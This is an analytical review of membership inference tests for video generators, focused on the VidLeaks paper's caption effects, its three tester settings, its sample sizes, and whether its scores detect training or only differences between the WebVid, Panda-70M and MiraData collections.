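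The rise in AUC from 80.67% to 85.25% with Doubao's captions could also have an explanation that doesn't involve memorization. A more detailed caption makes any generator's output closer to the target video and less varied. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the two AUCs correspond to gaps of 1.22 and 1.48 standard deviations between the groups' averages. Doubao's captions could produce that change by reducing random variation in the scores by 17%, with no change in the average gap. This would make any existing difference between WebVid and Panda-70M clips easier to detect, including one unrelated to training.

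Captions may also reveal which dataset a clip came from. A captioning model may mention a watermark or describe the on-screen text in a news studio. The generator would then draw a watermark for many WebVid clips and a news banner for some Panda-70M clips. If it draws one better than the other, the scores will differ between the datasets.

VidLeaks does not include the most useful control, which would be to repeat the caption comparison for SRF on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, without AnimateDiff's motion module. If Doubao's captions still beat the datasets' own by a similar margin, the gain could not come from memorized training videos. If the margin disappeared, memorization would be the likelier explanation. VidLeaks also lacks a second control that needs less compute, a classifier that predicts each video's dataset from its caption alone. If the first control suggested that memorization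 was not the cause, the classifier would help show whether dataset traces in the captions' wording explained the gain.

### Why some tests need the real caption

Training lowers a generator's loss on specific pairs of item and caption, so a grey-box test that looks for this improvement may need the exact pair. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *No Caption, No Problem*, measured the effect on a Stable Diffusion model fine-tuned on captioned pictures of Pokémon. When they replaced the training captions with machine-written ones, the average loss on members rose from 0.0253 to 0.0300, while the loss on non-members barely changed, from 0.0433 to 0.0432. This reduced the gap between members and non-members, which such a test depends on, by about a quarter.

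Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*. Their grey-box test, LoFIT, checks whether shifting the network's prediction towards the one it makes for a different caption would lower the loss. With the training captions, it had AUCs of 93.5% on Flickr30k, 95.4% on MS-COCO and 89.6% on the Pokémon pictures. With captions from BLIP-2, a public captioning model, the versions of LoFIT that compared only captions reached at most 68.4%, 76.3% and 62.1%.

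The Pokémon result suggests that an outsider would struggle to guess a developer's captions. BLIP wrote the captions in that dataset, and even substitutes from its successor, BLIP-2, weren't close enough to the originals.

Plain denoising loss performed almost the same with the new captions, but its AUCs were only between 52% and 58% even with the real ones. Cha and colleagues recovered much of LoFIT's performance by randomly changing the numerical encoding of the BLIP-2 caption, which raised the AUCs to 84.2%, 90.4% and 80.2%. The tester must edit the encoding directly, which requires more access than sending text. Cha and colleagues also tested video generators, but only with training captions.

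A test that judges the finished output seems less dependent on the caption's exact wording, because several descriptions might lead the generator to produce something like the target. The VidLeaks results are consistent with this, but those of an experiment on images are not.

*Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) infers membership from only the final image, although the tester also controls the starting noise. The tester takes the public model that the developer fine-tuned to make the target model, and runs its denoising process in reverse on the disputed image. This produces a starting noise that still contains faint traces of the image. The tester then gives the noise and the caption to the target model and measures how far the output is from the original image. When captions written by BLIP replaced the training captions, the AUC fell sharply on all three datasets tested.

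The table compares AUCs for the three lines of work. The LoFIT figures come from its simplest version, which compares the caption only with an empty prompt. Cha and colleagues ran this version in the same way with both kinds of caption.

| Test | Training data | Training caption | Machine-written caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, grey-box | Flickr30k | 90.0% | 68.0% |
| Cha and colleagues, grey-box | MS-COCO | 91.4% | 76.3% |
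| Cha and colleagues, grey-box | Pokémon | 78.1% | 53.0% |
| Lian and colleagues, final image | MS-COCO | 90.46% | 63.54% |
| Lian and colleagues, final image | Flickr | 76.23% | 57.82% |
| Lian and colleagues, final image | text-to-image-2M | 89.24% | 71.47% |
| Wang and colleagues, query-only | WebVid-10M | 80.67% | 82.92% |

Lian and colleagues suggest that tests of the final output may be especially sensitive to the caption, because the generator uses it in every denoising step and small differences can add up. Pang and Wang list a similar limitation of their black-box image attack, which depends on a captioning model tuned to the training captions.

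VidLeaks is therefore the exception. The image experiments in the table took members and non-members from the same dataset, so the attacks had to rely mostly on what the model learned in training, and the training caption helped. In VidLeaks, the two groups came from different datasets, and the training caption didn't help. An attack that mainly detected differences between the datasets would produce this pattern, since it wouldn't need the words used in training.

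A second difference between the experiments weakens this evidence. The image models were fine-tuned on at most 10,000 pictures, usually for many passes, so they could closely learn which caption went with which image. AnimateDiff trained on more than ten million clips, and the caption enters only through its frozen image layers. AnimateDiff therefore had little opportunity to learn WebVid's wording, which alone could explain why the training captions gave no advantage. This limited exposure also makes it less likely that the attack detects a memorized pairing of video and text. InstructVideo would be a better generator for the caption experiment because its base model, ModelScope, trained on WebVid's captions.

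### Optimizing a substitute instead of guessing

Jeon and colleagues avoid guessing the caption. Their method, MoFit, deliberately gives the model a mismatched condition, because a mismatch raises the loss on members more than on non-members. It has three steps:

1. The tester makes small changes to the disputed image until the model, given no caption, predicts the added noise almost perfectly. This produces a surrogate image that fits the model unusually well.
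2. The tester searches for the numerical encoding of a caption that best fits the surrogate image, starting from the encoding of a machine-written caption.
3. The tester pairs this encoding with the original image and subtracts the loss without a caption from the loss with the encoding. A large difference suggests membership.

The tester needs the surrogate image because fitting the encoding directly to the original image produces a good match for members and non-members alike, which shrinks the difference between them. On the Pokémon pictures, direct fitting had an AUC of 81.64%, against 97.30% for the full method.

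Jeon and colleagues compared MoFit with CLiD, an earlier test that also compares the loss with and without a caption. The table gives AUCs, with the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate in brackets:

| Test and condition | Pokémon | MS-COCO | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLiD, training caption | 99.17% (90.14%) | 90.27% (68.80%) | 95.13% (77.20%) |
| CLiD, machine-written caption | 83.43% (19.23%) | 86.53% (50.80%) | 85.16% (40.60%) |
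| MoFit, optimized encoding | 97.30% (50.48%) | 94.17% (47.00%) | 91.32% (53.20%) |

MoFit recovers most of the AUC lost when machine-written captions replace the training captions, and on MS-COCO it has a higher AUC than CLiD with the training captions. It recovers less at the strict threshold, where it identifies fewer members than CLiD with training captions on all three datasets and, on MS-COCO, slightly fewer than CLiD with machine-written captions.

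These results come from fine-tuned models. On ordinary pre-training images, Jeon and colleagues found that existing methods performed close to chance, so for Stable Diffusion 1.5 they used 431 images the model was already known to have memorized. At a 1% false positive rate, MoFit identified 41.30% of them, compared with 49.65% for CLiD with the real captions and 4.18% for CLiD with machine-written captions. MoFit is therefore useful for confirming memorization, but most people asking about their own work have no reason to think the model memorized it so strongly.

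MoFit needs gradients, so in practice the tester must have the weights, and it would not help someone who can only send prompts. It also takes seven to nine minutes per image, or about 50 to 60 days for 10,000 images on one machine. A video would probably take longer because its latent is larger.

A black-box tester might try something similar by rewording the prompt until the clips look as much like the target as possible. The poor result from fitting the encoding directly to the original image suggests this is risky. With enough attempts, the tester could probably find a prompt that works well for a non-member too, and the high SRF would then come from the search rather than from membership. The tester would have to use the same rewording procedure and number of attempts for the target and each known non-member.

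### When the service rewrites the prompt

A commercial service may rewrite the surrogate caption before the generator receives it, as Google's Veo does unless the caller turns off its prompt rewriter. The test then involves the training caption, the surrogate caption and the rewritten prompt, and the tester might see only the surrogate.

In the bicycle example, a rewriter might add golden evening light and a slow camera movement to make the clip more attractive. The target video has rain and a fixed camera, so SRF would probably fall even if the generator had trained on that video. The experiment with dropped words is little help here because it removed information from the prompt, while a rewriter can add details that contradict the target.

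The effect on TGS depends on whether the rewriter returns the same text each time, so that all the runs still share one prompt. If it writes a new version for each run, five runs use five different prompts, and some of the variation in steadiness comes from the wording. A member could then look like a non-member because one prompt specified a fixed camera and another a fast pan.

A rewriter could also improve the test. A developer has good reason to rewrite users' prompts in the style of the training captions, since the generator handles that style best. The rewritten prompt might then be closer to the real caption than anything the tester could write. But the rewriter would change prompts for non-members in the same way, so a higher SRF would not be evidence of membership without a comparison.

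The simplest precaution is to turn the rewriter off and record the setting. Where a service doesn't allow this, the tester can send known non-members through it at about the same time as the videos being tested, so that the rewriter affects both groups. This works only if the developer doesn't update the rewriter between the two sets of queries. A query-only tester has no known non-members to compare with, so they cannot separate the rewriter's effect from the generator's.

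## From scores to verdicts under three levels of prior knowledge

After generating clips and computing SRF and TGS, the tester still has to decide whether the video was in the training data. An SRF of 0.84 means little unless the tester knows what scores the generator produces for videos it never trained on. Wang and colleagues study testers with different amounts of this knowledge, each using a different rule to decide.

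### What each tester holds

Every tester has the target video, a captioning model and the ability to send prompts. They differ in what other videos they hold:

| Setting | Videos known to be members | Videos known to be non-members | Training captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | yes | yes | none |
| Reference-based | none | yes | none |
| Query-only | none | none | none |

Wang and colleagues call the supervised setting a theoretical upper bound and the query-only setting the most restrictive and practical one.

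This ranking of testers by prior knowledge comes from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests models that answer questions about images. The paper describes four testers, each with less prior knowledge than the one before. The "texts" in the table are the question and correct answer that accompany each image in training.

| Tester | Holds, besides the disputed images | How they decide |
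|---|---|---|
| Shadow model | the texts and a dataset similar to the target model's | train their own model and learn from it how members behave |
| Reference | the texts and some items with known membership | compare the disputed items with the known ones |
| Target-only | the texts | compare answers at a low and a high temperature |
| Image-only | nothing | check how similar repeated answers are |

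A tester who can only query a video generator has no training caption, so their position is closest to the image-only setting. TGS also resembles the image-only rule because both use consistency across repeated runs.

VidLeaks judges single videos, whereas Hu and colleagues judge sets, because single items barely distinguished members from non-members in their tests. On LLaVA, an open vision-language model, a single-item comparison had an AUC of 56.73%. The shadow-model tester's accuracy passed 80% with sets of five and reached 90% with sets of ten. VidLeaks reports AUCs of 78% to 97% for query-only testers of video generators using just one video. Hu and colleagues divided one dataset into members and non-members and trained the model themselves, so differences between datasets could not skew their results. The contrast is a reason to be careful with the VidLeaks figures.

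### Labels about the target, or a model of one's own

Wang and colleagues call the supervised tester's labelled videos a "shadow dataset", which is confusing because the tester trains no shadow model. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), the preprint of their 2017 paper. Their attacker builds several imitations of the target model using similar data, and so knows exactly which items were used to train each one. A classifier learns from the imitations and then judges the target model's outputs, as in Pang and Wang's attack on image generators. *ML-Leaks* (2018) reduces the computation by using a single shadow model.

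This attack works only as well as the shadow model imitates the target. When Hu and colleagues shrank the shadow dataset to a quarter of the size of the target's training set, the share of 40-item member sets that the attack caught fell from 82.2% to 62.8%. They attribute the drop to the shadow model fitting its smaller dataset more tightly, which leads the classifier to expect too strong a signal from members.

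Imitating a text-to-video generator would be much harder than imitating LLaVA, which Hu and colleagues note takes about a day to train on eight graphics processors. A rough copy of AnimateDiff would need millions of clips, although its method and training data are public. If a developer doesn't disclose the training data, the tester would also have to guess what to train the copy on.

A supervised tester in VidLeaks avoids all this, but must already know whether some videos were in the target model's training set. Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026), in *DistractMIA*, also assume labelled examples. Their attack on vision-language models inserts a distracting picture into the disputed image, and they use known members and non-members to choose the picture's content, size and position. They argue that developers often document their use of common public datasets, so a tester can take labelled examples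 from those datasets. They call these examples a "reference set", but a tester who holds them would count as supervised in VidLeaks.

If a developer documents all its training data, a video's owner can look the video up and doesn't need a membership test. Known members are useful when the developer discloses only part of the data, but the disputed video then comes from outside that part. A classifier trained on WebVid members may learn to recognize stock footage and miss a home video that the developer also used.

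A stock-footage company might be better placed to test for membership. Suppose it licensed 500 clips to a developer and suspects that the developer also took others. The licensed clips are likely members, and footage the company has filmed since the model's release cannot be. Both sets probably look much like the disputed clips, so the company could run a supervised test that is close to fair. Few owners have both kinds of footage.

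### Supervised: a small neural network

The supervised tester doesn't reduce SRF and TGS to one number each. They keep the SRF of every generated frame and the standard deviation at every position in the consistency lists, and join them into one list. For a clip of $N$ frames, that gives $N$ SRF values and $N-1$ TGS values:

$$x = [\text{SRF}_1, \dots, \text{SRF}_N,\; s[1], \dots, s[N-1]]$$

A 16-frame clip yields 31 numbers. The tester trains a small neural network with two hidden layers on the labelled videos. The network takes these numbers as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the video is more likely to be a member.

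Take the filmmaker's shot of a woman mending a bicycle, with invented numbers and clips of only three frames. The SRF values are 0.85, 0.86 and 0.81, which average 0.84. The TGS values are 0.015 and 0.025, which average 0.020. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network has no hidden layers, so it only multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. With weights of 2, 4 and 10 for the SRF values, −20 and −40 for the TGS values, and a constant of −11, the total is 0.94 and the output is

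$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.94}} = 0.72$$

Reversing the order of the SRF values would change the output to 0.78 but leave the average SRF unchanged, so the network can use patterns over time that averaging removes. An output of 0.72 doesn't mean there is a 72% chance that the developer used the shot, because the network was trained on roughly equal numbers of members and non-members.

The tables for the three settings give the AUC, followed in brackets by the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of the two scores combined.

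| Generator | SRF alone | TGS alone | Both | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 92.19% (26.89%) | 76.75% (2.52%) | 93.46% (49.58%) | 87.58% |
| Mira | 81.73% (11.00%) | 74.64% (6.00%) | 87.45% (12.00%) | 82.00% |
| InstructVideo | 97.29% (36.25%) | 84.07% (4.94%) | 98.04% (45.00%) | 94.77% |

### Reference-based: distance from known non-members

A reference-based tester can't train a classifier, because they have no examples of members. They run known non-members through the same procedure and calculate the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each score. They then measure how far the target video lies from the average, in standard deviations, which statisticians call a Z-score:

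$$A_{\text{SRF}} = \frac{S_{\text{SRF}} - \mu_{\text{SRF}}}{\sigma_{\text{SRF}}}, \qquad A_{\text{TGS}} = -\frac{S_{\text{TGS}} - \mu_{\text{TGS}}}{\sigma_{\text{TGS}}}$$

TGS has a minus sign because a low TGS suggests membership. The tester adds the two Z-scores with roughly equal weights and answers "member" if the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose the filmmaker tests 20 videos shot after the generator's release. Their SRF averages 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their TGS averages 0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.008. The bicycle shot, with an SRF of 0.84 and a TGS of 0.020, has Z-scores of 1.6 and 1.5, which add up to 3.1.

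If the two scores are independent and follow bell curves, 1% of non-members will have a sum above 3.29 and 5% will have one above 2.33. The shot therefore counts as a member at the 5% threshold but not at the 1% threshold.

Hu and colleagues use a similar calculation for sets, but divide by the uncertainty of the average instead of the spread of single items. With $\bar s_t$ and $\bar s_r$ for the average scores of the target and reference sets, $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_r$ for their standard deviations and $g_t$ and $g_r$ for their sizes, the test statistic is

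$$z = \frac{\bar s_t - \bar s_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2/g_t + \sigma_r^2/g_r}}$$

If the filmmaker had ten disputed shots with an average SRF of 0.84 and the same spread as the references, SRF alone would give 4.1, compared with 1.6 for the single shot. As with sets of images, the gain depends on independent evidence and well-matched references.

In VidLeaks the reference-based results are:

| Generator | SRF alone | TGS alone | Both | Accuracy, both |
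|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 82.70% (8.40%) | 82.63% (5.88%) | 88.68% (27.73%) | 82.84% |
| Mira | 83.15% (6.00%) | 73.75% (2.00%) | 85.34% (9.00%) | 77.00% |
| InstructVideo | 96.62% (27.16%) | 91.31% (17.28%) | 98.17% (59.26%) | 94.21% |

Wang and colleagues used 80% of the non-members as references and tested on the rest. On AnimateDiff, they also varied the number of references from 2 to 300. Three references gave an AUC of 88.66%, and with about 20 or more the AUC stayed above 88.5%. They conclude that a few non-members give a stable baseline.

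For ranking videos this is right, and the algebra explains why. Subtracting the averages shifts every video's total by the same amount, so the order depends only on

$$\frac{S_{\text{SRF}}}{\sigma_{\text{SRF}}} - \frac{S_{\text{TGS}}}{\sigma_{\text{TGS}}}$$

The references therefore affect the AUC only through the ratio of the two standard deviations, which sets the relative weight of the two scores. Even a bad estimate of this ratio lowers the AUC little. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, giving one score twice the weight of the other would lower the AUC on AnimateDiff from 88.7% to about 87.9%.

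Three references are far too few for a verdict. Suppose the tester uses one score that follows a bell curve and sets the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations above the average, which should wrongly flag 1% of non-members. With only three references, the average and standard deviation are rough estimates, so the test would wrongly flag about 9% of non-members, averaged over the possible choices of references. The rate is about 1.7% with 20 references and very close to 1% with 300. The AUC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

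### Query-only: a fixed sum

A query-only tester has nothing from which to calculate an average or a standard deviation, so they add the raw scores:

$$S_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{SRF}}\, S_{\text{SRF}} + w_{\text{TGS}}\,(1 - S_{\text{TGS}})$$

The tester fixes the weights in advance, and Wang and colleagues again make them roughly equal. With both weights at 1, the bicycle shot scores 0.84 + 0.98 = 1.82.

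| Generator | SRF alone | TGS alone | Both | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 81.61% (11.40%) | 71.07% (2.00%) | 82.92% (12.60%) | 76.60% |
| Mira | 77.18% (2.86%) | 64.27% (1.00%) | 77.66% (5.10%) | 72.55% |
| InstructVideo | 96.54% (48.88%) | 79.32% (9.68%) | 97.01% (62.28%) | 91.80% |

Equal weights on raw scores don't give the scores equal influence. In the invented example, SRF varies about six times as much as TGS among the non-members, so SRF largely decides the total. A second video with an SRF of 0.87 and a TGS of 0.044 scores slightly higher than the bicycle shot on the fixed sum, at 1.826. With Z-scores it falls far behind, at 0.7 against 3.1, because its clips are much less steady than those of a typical non-member.

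The gain from adding TGS is three to five times smaller in the query-only setting than in the reference-based one, as expected if real scores behave like this. But TGS is also a weaker score by itself in the query-only tests, so it has less to add under any rule.

A rough calculation can separate the two explanations. If we assume bell curves of equal width, we can calculate from the reference-based results how much the two scores overlap, then use that overlap to estimate what equally weighted Z-scores would have given on the query-only tests.

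| Generator | AUC points gained by adding TGS, reference-based | AUC points gained by adding TGS, query-only | Query-only AUC, reported | Query-only AUC with Z-scores, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 5.98 | 1.31 | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Mira | 2.19 | 0.48 | 77.7% | 76.8% |
| InstructVideo | 1.55 | 0.47 | 97.0% | 95.8% |

The estimates are all slightly below the reported figures, so the fixed sum does not seem to have hurt the results. TGS performed weakly in these tests, which is enough to explain the small gains. If SRF dominates the sum, that probably helped, because the weaker score should count for less.

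The missing threshold is a more serious problem. The filmmaker has a score of 1.82 but can't tell whether it is high. In the example, an average non-member would score 1.73, but a query-only tester by definition doesn't know that. Wang and colleagues say the score lets the tester rank candidate videos, which is true but doesn't help someone with only one video.

The figures at a 1% false positive rate have the same problem. Finding that threshold on AnimateDiff requires scoring hundreds of known non-members and seeing where the top 1% begins. The query-only tester has none, so they could catch 12.60% of members at that rate only by luck. The figure measures how well the scores separate members from non-members for a researcher who already knows the labels.

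The accuracy figures probably depend on labels too, although Wang and colleagues say they report them "without data-dependent calibration". If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 82.92% allows a balanced accuracy of at most about 75%, even with the best threshold. The reported accuracy is 76.60%. In the query-only results, all nine combinations of score and generator also reach or slightly exceed the maximum estimated this way. Small excesses are unsurprising because real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, but a threshold chosen without labels would be unlikely to come this close to the best one nine times. It seems more likely that the accuracies use the best threshold found afterwards.

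Hu and colleagues had the same problem with their target-only tester. Raising the temperature changes the answers for both members and non-members, so both kinds of set typically pass the conventional threshold for a significant difference. They therefore didn't use that threshold and reported only the AUC.

In practice, a query-only tester can easily become a reference-based one by filming 20 short videos and running them through the generator, which takes some extra queries. The query-only rule is more useful to someone who only needs a ranking, such as an archive deciding which 50 of its 10,000 clips to examine first.

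### The upper bound that isn't one

A supervised tester has known non-members as well as members, so they could ignore the members and use the reference-based rule. The best supervised rule therefore can't be worse than the best reference-based one. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they call their supervised results an upper bound.

The results violate the bound. On InstructVideo at a 1% false positive rate, the supervised tester identifies 45.00% of members, the reference-based tester 59.26% and the query-only tester 62.28%. The reference-based AUC on InstructVideo is also higher than the supervised AUC, but only by 0.13 points. The reference-based TGS exceeds the supervised TGS by six points on AnimateDiff and seven on InstructVideo.

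Chance could explain part of this. If the test sets held about 80 members, as the percentages imply, the gap between 45.00% and 59.26% is less than two standard errors, even before allowing for the uncertain threshold. The network may also have learned poorly from its few training videos, and its training optimizes average performance rather than the ranking of the top few non-members. A simple sum of Z-scores needs almost no training, so it avoids these problems.

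The supervised results come from one small network, and a stronger classifier might do better, so they aren't an upper bound on what a tester could find. They also don't isolate what the generator remembers, because a classifier with labels can learn any difference between WebVid and Panda-70M that shows up in the scores. This could be why SRF improves by nine points on AnimateDiff when the tester has labels but gets slightly worse on Mira.

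### How many videos the percentages rest on

Wang and colleagues give only approximate numbers of videos, but arithmetic on the percentages gives more exact ones, because each share has to be a whole number of members divided by the total. On AnimateDiff, the supervised and reference-based shares all fit the total of 119 that the ablations also implied. On InstructVideo, 45.00% is 36 members out of 80 and 59.26% is 48 out of 81. The same arithmetic gives the other totals:

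| Generator | Members tested, supervised and reference-based | Members tested, query-only |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 119 | 500 |
| Mira | 100 | 490 |
| InstructVideo | 80 or 81 | 403 |

This is an inference, and multiples of these numbers would fit equally well, though they would be hard to reconcile with roughly 500 members per generator. The 1.00% for TGS on Mira doesn't fit a total of 490. The three accuracies on Mira do, since each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 980 (490 members and 490 non-members).

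The switch to Z-scores can't have caused the gap between TGS's AUCs in the reference-based and query-only settings, but different test videos could explain some of it. The two AnimateDiff tests seem to have drawn on different pools of members, since a fifth of 500 is 100, not 119.

InstructVideo's results are harder to explain. Its smaller test set is about a fifth of 403, as expected, yet TGS's AUC differs by 12 points between the settings, far more than sampling error would typically produce. A different number of runs per prompt could also cause a gap, because TGS improves with more runs. The main supervised result on AnimateDiff matches the one with five runs, but Wang and colleagues don't report the number of runs for each setting and generator.

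The number of non-members matters even more for the strict threshold. On Mira, all the supervised and reference-based accuracies are multiples of half a percent, which fits 100 members and 100 non-members. A 1% false positive rate then allows one false positive, and the threshold that detects the most members is just above the second-highest of the 100 non-member scores. On average, about 2% of new non-members would score above that, so the true false positive rate is probably nearer 2% than 1%.

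If the InstructVideo test had only 80 non-members, one false alarm would make the false positive rate 1.25%. Keeping the rate below that would require a threshold above every non-member's score, so a single unusual clip from Panda-70M would determine the threshold.

One or two clips could also explain the most striking gain in the supervised results. On AnimateDiff, SRF alone identifies 32 of 119 members and TGS alone identifies 3, but together they identify 59. Wang and colleagues take such gains as evidence that the scores capture complementary aspects of memorization. But a couple of non-members may instead have had a very high SRF and unsteady clips. Adding TGS would then move them down the ranking and lower the threshold, so many more members would pass it. The AUC, which doesn't depend on so few videos, rose by only 1.3 points.

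### How many clips each setting needs

The number of clips depends mostly on how many known videos the tester has to run through the generator. The table is based on five runs per prompt, as in the largest experiment that Wang and colleagues report, and on using the same clips for SRF and TGS. It also gives the total length of the footage if each clip lasts eight seconds, the longest that Veo 3.1 offers.

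| Setting | Known videos | Clips up to the first verdict | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only | 0 | 5 | 40 seconds |
| Reference-based, smallest stable set | 20 | 105 | 14 minutes |
| Reference-based, as in the main results | about 400 | about 2,005 | about 4.5 hours |
| Supervised, as in VidLeaks | about 1,000 | about 5,005 | about 11 hours |

Each further target video requires only five more clips, because the tester can reuse the known videos' scores until the service updates its model or prompt rewriter. After an update, the tester has to score the known videos again.

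The 20 references in the second row are enough to combine the two scores, but not to set a strict threshold without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. Measuring a 1% false positive rate directly takes at least 100 non-members, or 500 clips. Measuring a 0.1% rate takes at least 5,000 clips, as many as the whole supervised experiment.

Someone with a tight budget could drop TGS and generate one clip per video. With 20 references, the first verdict would take 21 clips instead of 105. On AnimateDiff, dropping TGS would lower the reference-based AUC from 88.68% to 82.70%, or somewhat further if SRF depends on averaging over several clips. On InstructVideo, the AUC would only fall from 98.17% to 96.62%, but the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate would drop from 59.26% to 27.16%. The attack would miss more than half of the members it identified with TGS, although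 the test has about 80 members, so this amounts to 26 videos.

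## Whether the scores detect training or only a difference between datasets

All the members in the VidLeaks tests come from one collection and all the non-members from another. A score that reflects differences between the collections will therefore separate the two groups even if it doesn't detect training. Extra clips or reference videos don't help, because the collections still differ. If WebVid clips that AnimateDiff had never trained on scored as high as the WebVid clips in its training set, the AUC of 82.92% would be no evidence of memorization.

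### Blind classifiers against published attacks

Researchers first met this problem in language models. In 2024 Duan and colleagues took members from the Wikipedia and arXiv texts in the Pile, a public training collection, and non-members from later texts in the same two sources. Attacks on the Pythia models improved as the gap in dates widened, which suggests that the attacks were partly detecting a text's age.

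Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to beat published attacks with blind classifiers, which guess membership from the item alone and never query the target model. For WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark on which PETAL reached an AUC of 64%, their first classifier called a text a member if the latest date in it fell before 2023. This caught 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, while the best published attack caught 43.2%. A classifier that looked at which words a text contains caught 94.7%.

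| Benchmark | Measure | Best attack that queries a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, Wikipedia pages | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA, book excerpts | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Gutenberg, books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv, February against March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI, images with captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The last two benchmarks are the most worrying, because their builders had tried to remove the differences. The two groups of arXiv papers are only one month apart, yet the March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or the file name of a conference template. For LAION-MI, Dubiński and colleagues filtered both groups of images for quality, translated the non-members' captions into English, and kept a subset in which the two groups were hard to tell apart on average. Das and colleagues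 still found rare characters and phrases that identified some members. Groups that match on average can still contain a few unusual items that are easy to classify, and those items matter most at a strict threshold.

They conclude that such evaluations provide no evidence about whether a model leaks its training data. An attack that loses to a blind classifier may still detect some memorization, but the benchmark can't establish that it does.

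### The blind classifier in VidLeaks

Wang and colleagues anticipated the objection and built their own blind classifier. They turned each original video into a single vector with VideoCLIP, a model that represents whole videos, and trained a small neural network to separate members from non-members. The network never saw a generated clip. The table compares this classifier with the supervised attack. The figures in brackets are the share of members identified at a 1% false positive rate.

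| Generator | Blind classifier | VidLeaks, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 68.39% (3.36%) | 93.46% (49.58%) |
| InstructVideo | 75.27% (2.38%) | 98.04% (45.00%) |
| Mira | 82.05% (7.00%) | 87.45% (12.00%) |

The paper argues on two grounds that the attack does more than recognize which collection a video came from. First, the blind classifier does poorly at the strict threshold. Second, if the attack only recognized collections, it should do best where the collections differ most. But the blind classifier finds the largest difference for Mira, where the attack is weakest, and smaller ones for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, where the attack is strongest.

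The attack far outperforms the blind classifier on AnimateDiff and InstructVideo. On AnimateDiff, it caught 59 of 119 members at the strict threshold, while the classifier caught 4. The difference between datasets that the classifier found cannot explain the attack's results.

Wang and colleagues treat the small network's result as "an upper bound on the separability attributable purely to dataset statistics", but it is closer to a lower bound. The network was trained on perhaps 800 videos, with one VideoCLIP vector each, so it finds only some of the differences between the two collections, and a better classifier could find more. VideoCLIP is also an odd choice for this test, because the same kind of vector did no better than guessing when they used it to compare whole target videos with generated ones.

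On Mira, the reply's own numbers don't support it. The attack leads by 5.4 points, but with about 100 members and 100 non-members, each AUC has a sampling error of 2.5 to 3 points. In the supervised setting, SRF alone reaches 81.73%, slightly less than a blind classifier that never used Mira. The query-only attack reaches 77.66%, but comparing it with the blind classifier is unfair because that classifier was trained on labels.

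Another weakness of the argument from the pattern is that the blind classifier works on the videos directly, while the attack relies on a caption, a generator and a comparison of frames. Each of those steps preserves some differences between the collections and loses others, and the losses depend on the generator. Mira's developers concede that it falls well short of Sora, so it may blur differences that InstructVideo preserves. With only three generators, a mismatch in the ranking is weak evidence either way.

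### What separates the collections

One visible difference between the datasets is that WebVid clips carry a stock-library watermark and Panda-70M clips don't. Labeling every watermarked clip a member should therefore catch nearly all the members for AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, with hardly any false positives. The blind classifier's AUC of 68.39% means that it largely failed to detect this difference.

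Clip length alone might be enough to tell Mira's members from non-members. Ju and colleagues kept only clips longer than 40 seconds from their YouTube channels and from HD-VILA-100M, and these two sources supply about 47% of the full MiraData release. Panda-70M clips average 8.5 seconds. If no more than 1% of them run past 40 seconds, which seems plausible, a rule based only on length would identify nearly half of Mira's members at the strict threshold, compared with 12% for the VidLeaks attack.

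MiraData and Panda-70M both draw on HD-VILA-100M, but this shared source does little to make them similar. Ju and colleagues wanted long, continuous takes for MiraData and found only 195,000 suitable clips among the roughly 100 million in HD-VILA-100M, about one in 500. Most of the rest of MiraData is footage from stock sites, and the chosen YouTube channels add scenes from game engines, films and city tours.

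Checking for watermarks or clip length shows that the benchmark is easy, but VidLeaks uses neither. The differences between the collections must affect its SRF and TGS scores in some other way, and the dataset papers suggest two. Ju and colleagues measured average movement with optical flow and visual appeal with an automatic score, using 10,000 random clips each from WebVid-10M and Panda-70M and all of MiraData.

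| Dataset | Movement | Visual appeal | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVid-10M | 1.08 | 4.41 | 18 s |
| Panda-70M | 4.37 | 4.67 | 8.5 s |
| MiraData, full release | 5.22 | 5.01 | 72 s |

WebVid clips move about a quarter as much as Panda-70M clips. TGS tends to score calm scenes as members whether or not the generator trained on them, so this difference alone would help the attack on AnimateDiff and InstructVideo. MiraData clips move slightly more than Panda-70M clips, so the same effect would work against the attack on Mira, where TGS has its lowest AUC in all three settings. That AUC is still above 50%, so movement can't explain everything, but the TGS results match the differences between the collections more closely than the ranking argument suggests.

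Video length could affect SRF. For each generated frame, SRF keeps only the best-matching keyframes, and a longer video usually has more keyframes to match. Suppose a generated frame's similarity to any keyframe averages 0.75 and varies randomly by about 0.05. The best match will average about 0.78 among two keyframes and about 0.82 among eight, so the longer video scores higher without any memorization. Averaging over all keyframes would give 0.75 for both videos, and Wang and colleagues did find that averaging this way lowered the AUC.

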